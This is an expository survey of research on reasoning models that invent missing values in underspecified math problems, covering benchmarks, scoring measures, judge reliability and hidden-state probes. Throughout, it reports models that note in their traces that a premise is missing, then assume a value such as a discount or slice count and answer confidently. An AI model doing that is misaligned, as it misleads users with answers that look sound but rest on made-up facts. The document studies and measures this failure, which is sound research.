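# Methods that stop reasoning models from fabricating missing values in math problems

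## What a missing-premise problem is and how responses are scored

A missing-premise problem is a math problem that leaves out a fact or condition its answer depends on. Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of intermediate steps, called the trace, before they answer. Given a missing-premise problem, they often invent the missing value and calculate with it. People often leave things out of their questions, and an answer based on an invented number looks just like a sound one. Researchers have tried to prevent this by prompting the model, applying classifiers to its internal activity, interrupting its reasoning, and training it further.

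Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, give a small example. Jenny gives 1/3 of a pizza to Bill and 1/4 to Mark, and eats 2 slices herself. How many slices are left? Call the number of slices in the whole pizza N. Bill and Mark together take 7N/12, which leaves 5N/12, and Jenny's two slices bring that down to 5N/12 − 2. A pizza cut into 12 leaves 3 slices and a pizza cut into 24 leaves 8. Nothing in the text favors either. (The ordinary 8-slice pizza would leave one and a third.)

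A model might respond in any of these ways:

- Fabrication: it supplies a value and answers as if the problem had stated it. A pizza has 12 slices, so 3 are left.
- Abstention: it withholds a definite answer and says that the total number of slices is missing.
- Clarifying question: it asks how many slices the pizza had.
- Conditional answer: it gives 5N/12 − 2, where N is the number of slices.

Many studies count a clarifying question as abstention. For instance, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) counts hedging, "I don't know" and requests for clarification as abstention.

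A response counts as detecting a missing premise if it states anywhere, usually in the trace, that needed information is missing, even if a fabricated answer follows. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, only that Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and asked for the original price. The trace included several statements that the problem gave no discount, but the model then assumed a 25% discount and answered $26. Gu and colleagues call the shortfall between detection and abstention the detection-to-abstention gap.

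### When a problem counts as answerable

Fan and colleagues define the missing-premise problem formally. Let P be the stated premises and Q the question, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that resolve Q and follow logically from P. The problem is answerable when that set has exactly one member:

|F(P, Q)| = 1

If removing one premise leaves a set P′ for which |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1, the result is a missing-premise problem. For example, F = {3} when the text includes the premise "the pizza has 12 slices", but no number follows from the text once that premise is removed.

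"Not exactly one" means the set can contain no answers or several. On a strict reading, the pizza problem's answer set is empty, because neither 3 nor 8 follows from what the problem states. Gu and colleagues refer to the answers that the context supports, which allows a looser reading where 3, 8, 13 and so on all belong to the set. The problem counts as missing a premise on both readings, because neither gives exactly one answer.

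The same condition also covers problems with contradictory premises. Suppose the text stated that the pizza has 12 slices and that Bill's third is 5 slices. No count would fit both statements, and no extra fact would help, so the useful response is to point out the conflict. Several popular test sets mix contradictory problems with missing-premise ones. Sets made only by deleting premises from consistent problems avoid this, because deletion cannot create a contradiction.

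A competition problem that is too hard for a small model still has one answer, unlike a problem with a missing premise. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, therefore separate "objective unsolvability" from "subjective capability". A prompt can fail to distinguish the two. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, append an instruction to every problem to reply "I don't know" if the model does not know the answer, which suits a hard problem as well as a defective one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tell the model to reply "I don't know" only if a problem lacks information or has no solution, and to give a reason, which they then check.

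Finally, missing-premise problems differ from ambiguous ones. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, treat a word problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values the text assigns, and a target variable. A text is ambiguous if it translates into more than one such system, each of which may be solvable. It is underspecified if the translation is clear but the target's value does not follow. The pizza problem is underspecified because readers would write down the same equations and be unable to find the answer. It is also what Li and colleagues call 1-sufficient, meaning that one more value is enough to determine the answer. Asking for either N or Bill's slice count would work, since the slice count determines N.

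### How researchers build test problems

The simplest way to create a missing-premise problem is to delete a sentence that contains a number. In *Pause or Fabricate*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this to GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, and to the MetaMATH math set. An automated check confirms that each shortened problem is unsolvable, and people review a random sample. Fan and colleagues take GSM8K problems with two or three numerical conditions, delete one condition at random, and have people discard any problems that are still solvable, which leaves 582. They saw no workable filtering rule for the competition-level MATH 500 set, so they read all 500 problems and chose 58 by hand. They also add 50 formulas with undefined symbols ("What is the value of ln(a + b)?") and 300 items whose story and question don't match, such as a story about cookies that ends with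 a question about pencils.

QuestBench removes information at the level of variables rather than sentences. Annotators first solve each problem and discard it if it is too ambiguous to solve or their answer differs from the key. They then translate it into variables and equations, and software checks that the equations yield the right answer. Li and colleagues then withhold one value needed to find the target variable, along with any irrelevant facts, and have annotators reword the text to match. This process is slow, but it records exactly which value is missing.

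Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, generates problems from scratch. Each is a tree in which every node is the price of a food and every link is a sentence relating two prices. For example, a burger costs 14 dollars. Three scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers, so one costs 8. A BLT sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three scrambled eggs, so it costs 11. Removing the sentence that links eggs to burgers leaves one equation with two unknowns, the prices of the egg and the BLT. The tree structure guarantees that the cut problem has no answer, and it lets Ouyang set the length of the chain and the position of the cut. The problems are narrow in scope, since all of them are about food prices.

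*Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduces UMWP, a set of 2,600 answerable and 2,600 unanswerable word problems. Two annotators altered existing problems to make them unanswerable, and an altered problem was kept only if all three validators marked it unanswerable. Only 32% of the unanswerable problems simply omit key information, while 49% make a key condition vague ("some emails in the morning"). The rest have unrealistic conditions (11%), ask about an object the text never mentions (4%), or lack a question (5%).

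Song and colleagues apply the same five kinds to competition mathematics in their SUM dataset. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini problems from a collection of about 40,000 and let it choose a suitable alteration for each one or decline. In one altered problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. The original says that the integers start with 1, so the answer is 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69. Without that condition, there are other solutions, such as the integers 27 to 44 with 37 erased. Spotting the missing premise here takes algebra, whereas in the pizza problem it is obvious.

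Deleting a number from a problem does not always remove a premise needed to solve it. If the pizza problem had stated both the 12 slices and Bill's 4, either could be deleted and the answer would still be 3. Some numbers are irrelevant to the question, and readers can supply others, such as the number of days in a week, from common knowledge. If a solvable problem is mislabeled "unanswerable", a model that solves it correctly is scored as having fabricated a value, and in training it loses reward for a correct answer. An alteration can also be too crude to test anything. Song and colleagues give the example of a clock that shows 25:15.

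The share of faulty rewrites depends on which model produces them. Two authors reviewed 300 random samples and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, against 66.78% of those by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning. Most of GPT-4o's failures were problems that still had an answer or were trivially broken. The reviewers' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 246 problems in the SUM test set did pass human verification.

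Contamination is also a concern for every set derived from public problems, because a model trained on the original problem might fill in the missing premise from memory. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own benchmarks, and Ouyang gives it as one reason for generating new problems.

### The measures

Take n missing-premise problems and a separate set of m answerable ones. The first three measures below follow Gu and colleagues.

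| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Detection rate (DR) | responses that detect the gap ÷ n |
| Overall abstention rate (OAR) | responses that abstain ÷ n |
| Abstention given detection (A@D) | responses that detect and abstain ÷ responses that detect |
| Over-refusal | abstentions on answerable problems ÷ m |
| Accuracy | correct answers on answerable problems ÷ m |

Suppose a model detects the missing premise in 60 of 100 missing-premise problems and abstains on 24 of those 60, and on no others. Its DR is 60%, its OAR is 24%, its A@D is 40%, and its detection-to-abstention gap is 36 points. A@D can overstate how well a model does if it rarely detects anything. A model that detects the missing premise in only 10 problems and abstains on all 10 scores 100%, regardless of the other 90. OAR can also be misleading, because a model that refuses everything scores 100% on it. That problem is visible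 only on the answerable problems, where the model's over-refusal is 100% and its accuracy is zero.

Two details in how Gu and colleagues calculate their figures affect any comparison. Their tables report A@D as OAR ÷ DR, which matches the definition only if every response that abstains also detects the missing premise. Five annotators checked 200 abstentions and found that all 200 did. Their "correct rate" on answerable problems seems to leave abstentions out of the denominator. One intermediate model in their ablations answers 76.8% of those problems but has a correct rate of 89.0%, which would be impossible if both were percentages of all answerable problems. If the correct rate does exclude abstentions, the model solved about 68% of all answerable problems.

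Other studies use different measures under similar names. Qiu and colleagues' "premise detection" counts the incomplete problems that a model correctly identifies by writing "insufficient information" in its answer field, which is closer to OAR than to DR. Their set-up runs over several turns, so a model can reach this verdict after negative feedback on its first attempt. Sun and colleagues use the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of unanswerable problems that the model flags and P is the share of its flags that are correct, so over-refusal lowers the score. Liu and colleagues report how often the model abstains and how often its stated reason is correct. QuestBench is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the question it should ask from a list, which is easier than noticing unprompted that a question is necessary.

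People also sometimes misjudge whether a problem is answerable. Five volunteers averaged an F1 of 93.16% on 200 UMWP problems. In an online experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the 83 participants left after exclusions recognized unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, but on math they were better at recognizing answerable ones.

### Who does the scoring

Traces can be thousands of words long, so researchers usually have another language model, called the judge, do the scoring. Fan and colleagues show GPT-4o the last two paragraphs of a response and ask whether the response contains an answer or a statement that the conditions are insufficient. To find where doubt first appears in a trace, they give GPT-4o the trace one paragraph at a time. They found this judgement "not very stable" and ran it three times.

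Gu and colleagues tested their judge against human annotators. Five people with master's-level training in computer science and AI labeled 300 responses for detection and 300 for abstention. They agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was above 0.85). The judge matched their consensus in 95.67% of the detection cases (13 errors) and 96.33% of the abstention cases (11 errors). Errors at this rate could account for a gap of two or three percentage points between methods, but not a gap of 20 or 30.

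The annotators' guidelines were written to match the judge's prompts, so their agreement with the judge shows that both apply the same definition, but not that the definition is good. The detection prompt also states that the question lacks information, and the abstention prompt includes the correct label, either of which could change the judge's decision in a borderline case.

Song and colleagues use a simpler scoring rule, looking for the exact words "I don't know" in the final-answer box. This rule is easy to apply but gives no credit for asking how many slices there were. Sun and colleagues, who also use a simpler method, compare each response with a list of typical refusals and search it for algebraic expressions. Across five models, their method agreed with human raters with kappas from 0.757 to 0.891.

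That search for expressions reveals a disagreement about how to score conditional answers. Sun and colleagues count 5N/12 − 2 as a success because it shows that the model has recognized an unknown. Fan and colleagues' prompt for their formula and mismatched sets treats "a number or formula with variables" as an answer, and therefore a failure. Gu and colleagues use the same wording for the judge that assigns rewards during training. Neither prompt specifies how to score a response that says the slice count is missing and then gives the formula, which is arguably the most helpful response.

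### Reading and training the models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from the hidden state. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability, p = σ(θ · x), where x is the hidden state, θ is the weights and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues train one probe per layer on traces from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. A probe that works shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not whether the model uses it in choosing an answer.

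Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example responses, which it learns to reproduce token by token. Gu and colleagues first use 1,091 such examples to teach a response format. Reinforcement learning trains the model on responses it writes itself, without examples to copy. A rule or a judge assigns each response a reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the variant of reinforcement learning behind several of the methods. For each problem the model samples a group of responses, and each response gets an advantage

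Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Say a model writes eight responses to the pizza problem, and two abstain (reward 1) while six fabricate (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fabrication −0.58. Training shifts probability accordingly, with a limit on how far one update can go. Song and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues use an older relative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which normally trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of taking the group's average. If all eight responses fabricate, every reward equals the mean, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from that problem.

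## What untreated models do when a value is missing

Reasoning models write much longer responses when a problem lacks a premise. Fan and colleagues measured this in April 2025 on seven reasoning models and five instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces. The table shows their results for the 582 shortened GSM8K problems and the complete originals. R1-Distill models are smaller models trained to imitate the responses of DeepSeek-R1.

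| Model | Tokens, premise missing | Tokens, complete problem | Ratio | Abstention, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning* | | | | |
| o1 | 838 | 348 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 762 | 449 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 1,516 | 384 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2,302 | 519 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,246 | 1,226 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 5,024 | 1,896 | 2.6 | 16.0% |
| *Instruction-tuned* | | | | |
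| GPT-4o | 202 | 212 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 219 | 246 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 103 | 156 | 0.7 | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 131 | 148 | 0.9 | 53.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | 210 | 216 | 1.0 | 47.8% |

The remaining reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote 4,780 tokens on average when a premise was missing. Fan and colleagues list identical response lengths on complete problems for QwQ and s1.1 on two different problem sets, so one of the two is probably a copying error and the s1.1 ratio is uncertain. They summarize the increase in length as 2 to 4 times. The instruction-tuned models wrote about as much as they did on complete problems, or less.

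Despite their extra text, most of the reasoning models abstained on a quarter of the problems or fewer, while the instruction-tuned models abstained on about half. OpenAI's o1 is an exception, with the highest abstention rate in the table.

The pattern varies across the other three problem sets, and the advantage of the instruction-tuned models is clearest where the missing premise is easy to spot. On the 50 formulas with undefined symbols, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 12,911 tokens and GPT-4o 338. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 6% of them and QwQ on none. Because the judge counted a formula as an answer, some of these failures may be responses that just returned the expression. Most models abstained on at least 84% of the stories with mismatched questions, but s1.1 and QwQ abstained on only about 57%. On the competition problems, Gemma-2 had the highest abstention rate, at 38.5%, while GPT-4o,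 Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1 each abstained on 15.4%. That set has only 58 problems, so one problem shifts a score by about two points.

### What the longer traces contain

When a premise is missing, reasoning traces contain more guesses and second thoughts. In Fan and colleagues' word counts for GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" 44.7 times per response when a premise was missing and 4.3 times when the problem was complete. "Alternatively" rose from 1.7 to 16.9. Both counts rose about tenfold, while the responses were only 2.6 times as long, so the extra length explains only part of the increase.

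In one s1.1 trace, the model repeatedly rereads the question, recalls background knowledge, proposes an assumption, doubts it, and pauses to check earlier steps. It then returns to the question, which still lacks the value, so none of these steps can settle the answer.

They also tried to measure the repetition by splitting s1.1's responses into paragraphs and scoring every pair for similarity, with 1 meaning that two paragraphs have the same meaning. The average was 0.50 when a premise was missing and 0.45 otherwise. The difference is small, and the comparison includes only responses of more than 50 paragraphs. Since s1.1 averaged 29 paragraphs on complete problems, the complete-problem group contains only its unusually long responses, which may also be repetitive. The word counts are better evidence of looping.

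Models usually doubt the problem early in their reasoning. Fan and colleagues could read the traces of four open models, and they used GPT-4o to find the first paragraph in each trace that questioned whether the problem was solvable. On the GSM8K problems, GPT-4o found such a paragraph in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, 99.6% of QwQ's, 100% of s1.1's and 83.3% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's. Its average position ranged from paragraph 1.6 for s1.1 to paragraph 3.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

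The judge reads dozens of paragraphs one by one, so false alarms could inflate these rates. But false alarms would be scattered through the trace, and these detections cluster at the start. It is harder to rule out that the judge would also find doubt in traces for complete problems, because Fan and colleagues give suspicion rates only for problems with a missing premise. Some of this early doubt may therefore be habitual and have little to do with the missing premise.

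### How the responses end

A response that loops may never reach an answer. Liu and colleagues therefore sort responses into three types:

- Correct abstention: the model says that the problem cannot be answered, typically with "I don't know".
- Hallucinated answer: the model supplies the missing details and gives a complete solution. This is fabrication.
- Cognitive fixation: the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens, often after it has recognized that the problem is unanswerable.

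These are the shares for three models on the altered competition problems of the SUM dataset:

| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

Endless reasoning was about twice as common as fabrication in all three. The prompt permitted "I don't know" and ruled out added assumptions, so these results are for models that had already been warned.

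The token limit affects how failures split between fabrication and fixation. A model cut off at 10,000 tokens might have abstained or fabricated a value with 30,000, and a tighter limit would have turned some finished answers into fixation. The limit has less effect on the share of correct abstentions, though a longer run could raise it. A study that forces the model to answer at a fixed point will record no fixation and may record more fabrication as a result.

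An example of each failure shows how they differ. One problem asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗. In the fixated response, the model repeatedly wrote "Wait", restated that ⊗ combines two nonzero numbers, and tried another reading. It wrote that the problem might lack information, then turned to whether the operation was associative. In another problem, a television advertisement sells an appliance for three payments of $29.98. The model added a $9.99 shipping charge that is not in the text and calculated a saving from it without visible hesitation. Such an exact figure looks more like a memory of the original competition problem than a guess. If so, the model may never have detected that a value was missing, and attention to its doubts would not have prevented the error.

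Problem difficulty also matters. On 300 unanswerable problems from UMWP, most of them at grade-school level, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained 30.7% of the time and Qwen3-8B 80.0%. On the SUM problems, the larger model in each family abstained more often. The rate rose from 21.1% to 37.0% between the 7B and 14B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, and from 47.2% to 54.2% between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

### How much text follows the first doubt

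Qiu and colleagues measure how long a model carries on after it first expresses uncertainty:

GapRatio = (T − S) / T

T is the number of tokens in the response, and S is the position of the token where doubt first appears. If a model writes 1,000 tokens and first expresses doubt at token 370, its GapRatio is 0.63. Before any training, the average GapRatio on three of Fan and colleagues' sets was 0.63 for the mismatched stories, 0.43 for the formulas and 0.37 for the GSM8K problems. The models correctly identified the problem as incomplete in 49%, 30% and 45% of cases respectively.

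In a typical response, the model writes a phrase such as "we need to know" in the first half, soon follows it with "let us assume", and then calculates at length from the invented value. The models in this study have only 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and some almost never stopped at the missing value. On Qiu and colleagues' own shortened GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct identified 4.6% as incomplete and Qwen3-1.7B identified 52.6%, although both had up to four turns and received negative feedback whenever they tried to solve one.

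GapRatio falls if the model stops sooner after its first doubt, but it also falls if the doubt comes later, which is no improvement. Even a 40-token response scores close to 1 if it opens by saying the number of slices is missing and spends the rest explaining why. The measure also depends on what counts as doubt. "We need to know the price of an egg" could be counted, though it is an ordinary way to start solving a complete problem.

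Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how much of the trace a model writes before it first mentions missing information. They had a language model label each sentence of the trace by whether it mentioned missing information. The labeling model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of sentence, was 0.87 on more than 700 sentences that one of the researchers had labeled by hand. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models wrote at least about three quarters of the trace after first mentioning that something was missing.

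These models kept reasoning even though the prompt explicitly instructed them to stop immediately and abstain if information was missing. Some filled the gap with an estimate. For a question about students on a campus, a model might assume a typical number of students and calculate with it. People who answered unanswerable questions tended to draw on their own situation instead, for example by naming the prime minister of the country they lived in.

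### Noticing the gap and acting on it

Gu and colleagues tested two open reasoning models on math problems with missing premises and on history, science, mathematics and medicine questions with missing context. They scored detection and abstention separately so they could tell where responses go wrong.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 45.3% | 52.9% |
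| Overall abstention rate | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Abstention given detection | 41.1% | 40.0% |
| Detection-to-abstention gap | 26.7 points | 31.8 points |
| Tokens, information missing | 2,606 | 2,839 |
| Tokens, complete questions | 1,687 | 2,658 |

Out of 100 questions with missing information, the DeepSeek model failed to notice the problem in about 55, noticed it but answered anyway in 27, and abstained on 19. For the Qwen model, the numbers are 47, 32 and 21. When they noticed the problem, both models abstained only about two times in five. Failing to notice it was the more common error, so even if they had abstained every time they noticed, they would still have answered about half of the questions.

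These detection rates are far below the 83% to 100% that Fan and colleagues found, although one of the models here is a smaller relative of one of theirs. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Fan and colleagues counted any paragraph that expressed doubt about solvability, while Gu and colleagues' judge had to find that the trace recognized missing or insufficient information. A missing number is also easier to overlook in a medical history than in a three-sentence grade-school problem about running sprints. The higher figures therefore don't show that reasoning models nearly always detect a missing premise. In both studies, most responses that contained a detection still went on to give an answer or reached no conclusion.

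Not every reasoning model doubles the length of its response when a premise is missing. The DeepSeek model wrote 54% more tokens, but Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote only 7% more. The Qwen model already writes long traces for complete questions, so it has less room to lengthen them.

### Comparing reasoning models with their instruction-tuned siblings

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides reasoning training, so comparing them does little to isolate the effect of that training. Fan and colleagues' results include one fairer comparison, between the reasoning model s1.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned model it was trained from. s1.1-32B abstained on 16.0% of the shortened GSM8K problems, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained on 44.0%.

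In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made this comparison across many kinds of question. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and built three more, giving over 35,000 unanswerable questions. These fall into six groups: questions with no known answer, false premises, subjective questions, questions whose answers may have changed since training, missing context, and unclear intent. Missing context is closest to a missing-premise problem. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight.

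The math and science questions come from GSM8K and two multiple-choice exam collections, GPQA and MMLU, with everything before the final question deleted. This is cruder than deleting one premise, and the gap should be easier to notice. UMWP is the fourth set. The main measure is the overall abstention rate, based on the final response alone. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

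Reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than their non-reasoning counterparts in a comparison of s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The decline also appeared on the math and science sets. s1.1 still answered more of the complete questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it could read the reasoning traces as well as the final responses.

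The token limit could have exaggerated the decline. The researchers cut off each trace at 4,000 tokens and then forced a final answer. In Fan and colleagues' tests, s1.1 averaged more than 5,000 tokens on missing-premise problems, so the cutoff must have interrupted many traces mid-loop. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. If the cutoff were suppressing abstention, raising the limit should have increased abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on complete questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat on the shortened GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

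Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the comparison with six pairs of models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Olmo, Falcon and Phi models. They drew 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from the grade-school part of QuestBench and its counterpart with complete problems. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining on average, because of results from four of the six pairs. This is not clear evidence of better judgment, since a model that calls too many problems unanswerable would show the same pattern. The evidence on length was weaker than Fan and colleagues'. Traces for unanswerable questions were at least as long as those for answerable ones, and the researchers put the probability that they were longer at 85%.

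Both studies link the decline to reasoning training because the paired models share an origin. Neither shows why a model continues after writing that something is missing. Reasoning training changes several things at once, including the length of the traces, the practice problems and the rewarded behavior. Fan and colleagues suspect that developers put too little limit on length during reinforcement learning, and that imitation then spreads the habit to other models. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect rewards that favor definite, confident answers. Alternatively, "maybe the problem is missing something" may be a stock phrase in traces that has little influence on the answer. These explanations would all produce the same transcripts, so telling them apart requires an intervention, such as changing the rewards, or a look inside the model, such as reading its hidden states.

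### How people compare

People don't seem to need extra time to recognize an unanswerable question. Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 participants online and analyzed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant worked through six questions from a pool of 24, half of them math problems from QuestBench and half common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. For each question, they first pressed a button to mark it "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

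Participants' total response times did not differ reliably between answerable and unanswerable questions. On the math problems, they took, if anything, slightly longer over the answerable ones. Harder answerable problems tended to take longer than easy ones, but difficulty did not affect response times on unanswerable problems. This fits the idea that people stop searching for a solution once they notice that something is missing. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants.

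The comparison is loose, though. The participants had seen an example of each type and had to judge whether a question was answerable before typing anything. The models were also instructed to determine whether the information was sufficient, but they were given no examples and could write freely. The researchers picked the 24 questions for naturalness, while the models were tested on a much larger and less tidy set. Response time is also an indirect measure of reasoning, since it includes reading and typing.

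### Larger and newer models

Most of the models discussed so far are small or date from 2024 and early 2025. Gu and colleagues also report that a group of closed and open models abstained on 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information while answering most complete ones correctly. The 18.6% figure matches their 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so it doesn't describe the large commercial systems.

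Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, tested eleven larger models on flawed problems in advanced mathematics. The newest of these models date from about late 2025 and early 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. SOOHAK is a collection of new problems, mostly written by professional mathematicians and graduate students. Its 340 Challenge problems have definite answers. The 99 problems in its Refusal set come from submissions that the organizers rejected as ill-posed because they lacked an assumption, contradicted themselves or had more than one answer.

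The flaws are therefore real mistakes by people who thought their problems were sound, rather than deletions made for a test. The organizers kept the problems private, so a model could hardly have memorized a correct original. But a score on this set covers both contradictions and missing premises, and Son and colleagues don't separate the two.

A response counts as correct only if it says that the problem is underspecified or has no well-defined answer as written. A refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics fails. Each model tried every problem three times.

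| Model | Refusal, average | Refusal, at least one of three | Challenge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 41.1% | 55.6% | 18.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 35.4% | 47.5% | 18.4% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 30.0% | 42.4% | 13.9% |
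| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 27.6% | 35.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

No model's average reached 50%. How well a model solved the hard problems did not predict how well it rejected the flawed ones. Gemini-3-Pro solved three times as many Challenge problems as GLM-5 but recognized fewer flaws. GLM-5's lead may partly reflect a tendency to call any difficult problem flawed. An over-refusal rate on the Challenge problems would show whether it does, but the Challenge score does not separate refusals from wrong answers.

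The second column shows how inconsistent the models are. GLM-5 identified the flaw at least once in 73.7% of the problems, but in only about half of its attempts overall. So on many problems, it correctly identified the flaw in one attempt and gave a confident answer in another. An inconsistent ability like this might be easier to strengthen than one that is absent.

Larger models were not reliably better at recognizing flawed problems. Within the standard Qwen3 family, the share of flawed problems recognized at least once fell from 11.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 5.1% at 8 billion, then rose to 28.3% at 32 billion. The 235-billion-parameter thinking model recognized 5.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that size had almost no effect on abstention when they compared Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, so the gains Liu and colleagues saw between their smaller and larger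 models may not continue.

More reasoning didn't help reliably either. Raising GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high effort increased the share of Challenge problems it solved at least once from 18.5% to 26.5%, but the share of flaws it recognized fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. Allowing it five times as many tokens brought these figures to 29.7% and 55.6%. The eight-point drop represents only eight of 99 problems, so it is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm. For Qwen3-235B, the same increase in tokens raised recognition from 5.1% to 9.1%, so its default limit of 16,384 tokens explains little of its poor score.

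## What probes of hidden states show

Expressions of doubt in a reasoning trace may be stock phrases, so researchers have also looked in a model's hidden states for evidence that it detects a missing premise. Probes trained on these states correctly predict most of the time whether a problem is answerable. Some researchers conclude that the models know a premise is missing and answer anyway, but a probe can succeed for other reasons.

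### Building an answerability probe

Liu and colleagues trained probes on five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

1. They drew 2,200 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM, 2,000 for training and 200 for choosing a layer.
2. Each model wrote a trace for every problem, and the researchers sampled 1,000 tokens from each trace.
3. For each sampled token, they recorded the output of the attention step, in which a layer gathers information from earlier tokens. The layer then adds this output to the token's hidden state, and they recorded it before that addition.
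4. They trained one linear probe per layer to predict whether a token came from a trace on an unanswerable problem. They kept the layer whose probe did best on the 200 pairs.
5. To judge a new trace, they averaged the probe's outputs over all the tokens so far. An average above 0.5 counted as "unanswerable".

If the probe gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for the first three tokens, their average of 0.53 is already just high enough for a verdict of "unanswerable". Each token has the same label as its problem, even where the model is only restating the question.

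The accuracy of this running average rose steadily over the trace and ended above 0.8 for most of the models. The table gives the AUROC for complete traces. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random unanswerable problem above a random answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Model | Layer | AUROC on SUM | AUROC on UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22 | 0.879 | 0.871 |
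| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30 | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 0.925 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 0.936 | 0.970 |

People, not o3-mini, altered the UMWP problems, and the probes weren't trained on them, so the probes can't be relying only on quirks of o3-mini's style. But UMWP has the same five kinds of alteration as SUM, including some as obvious as leaving out the question.

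Some of the rise in accuracy may come from averaging over more tokens. A few unusual tokens can shift the average a lot early in a trace, but they have less effect as the trace grows. Accuracy could therefore rise even if each token carried the same amount of information throughout.

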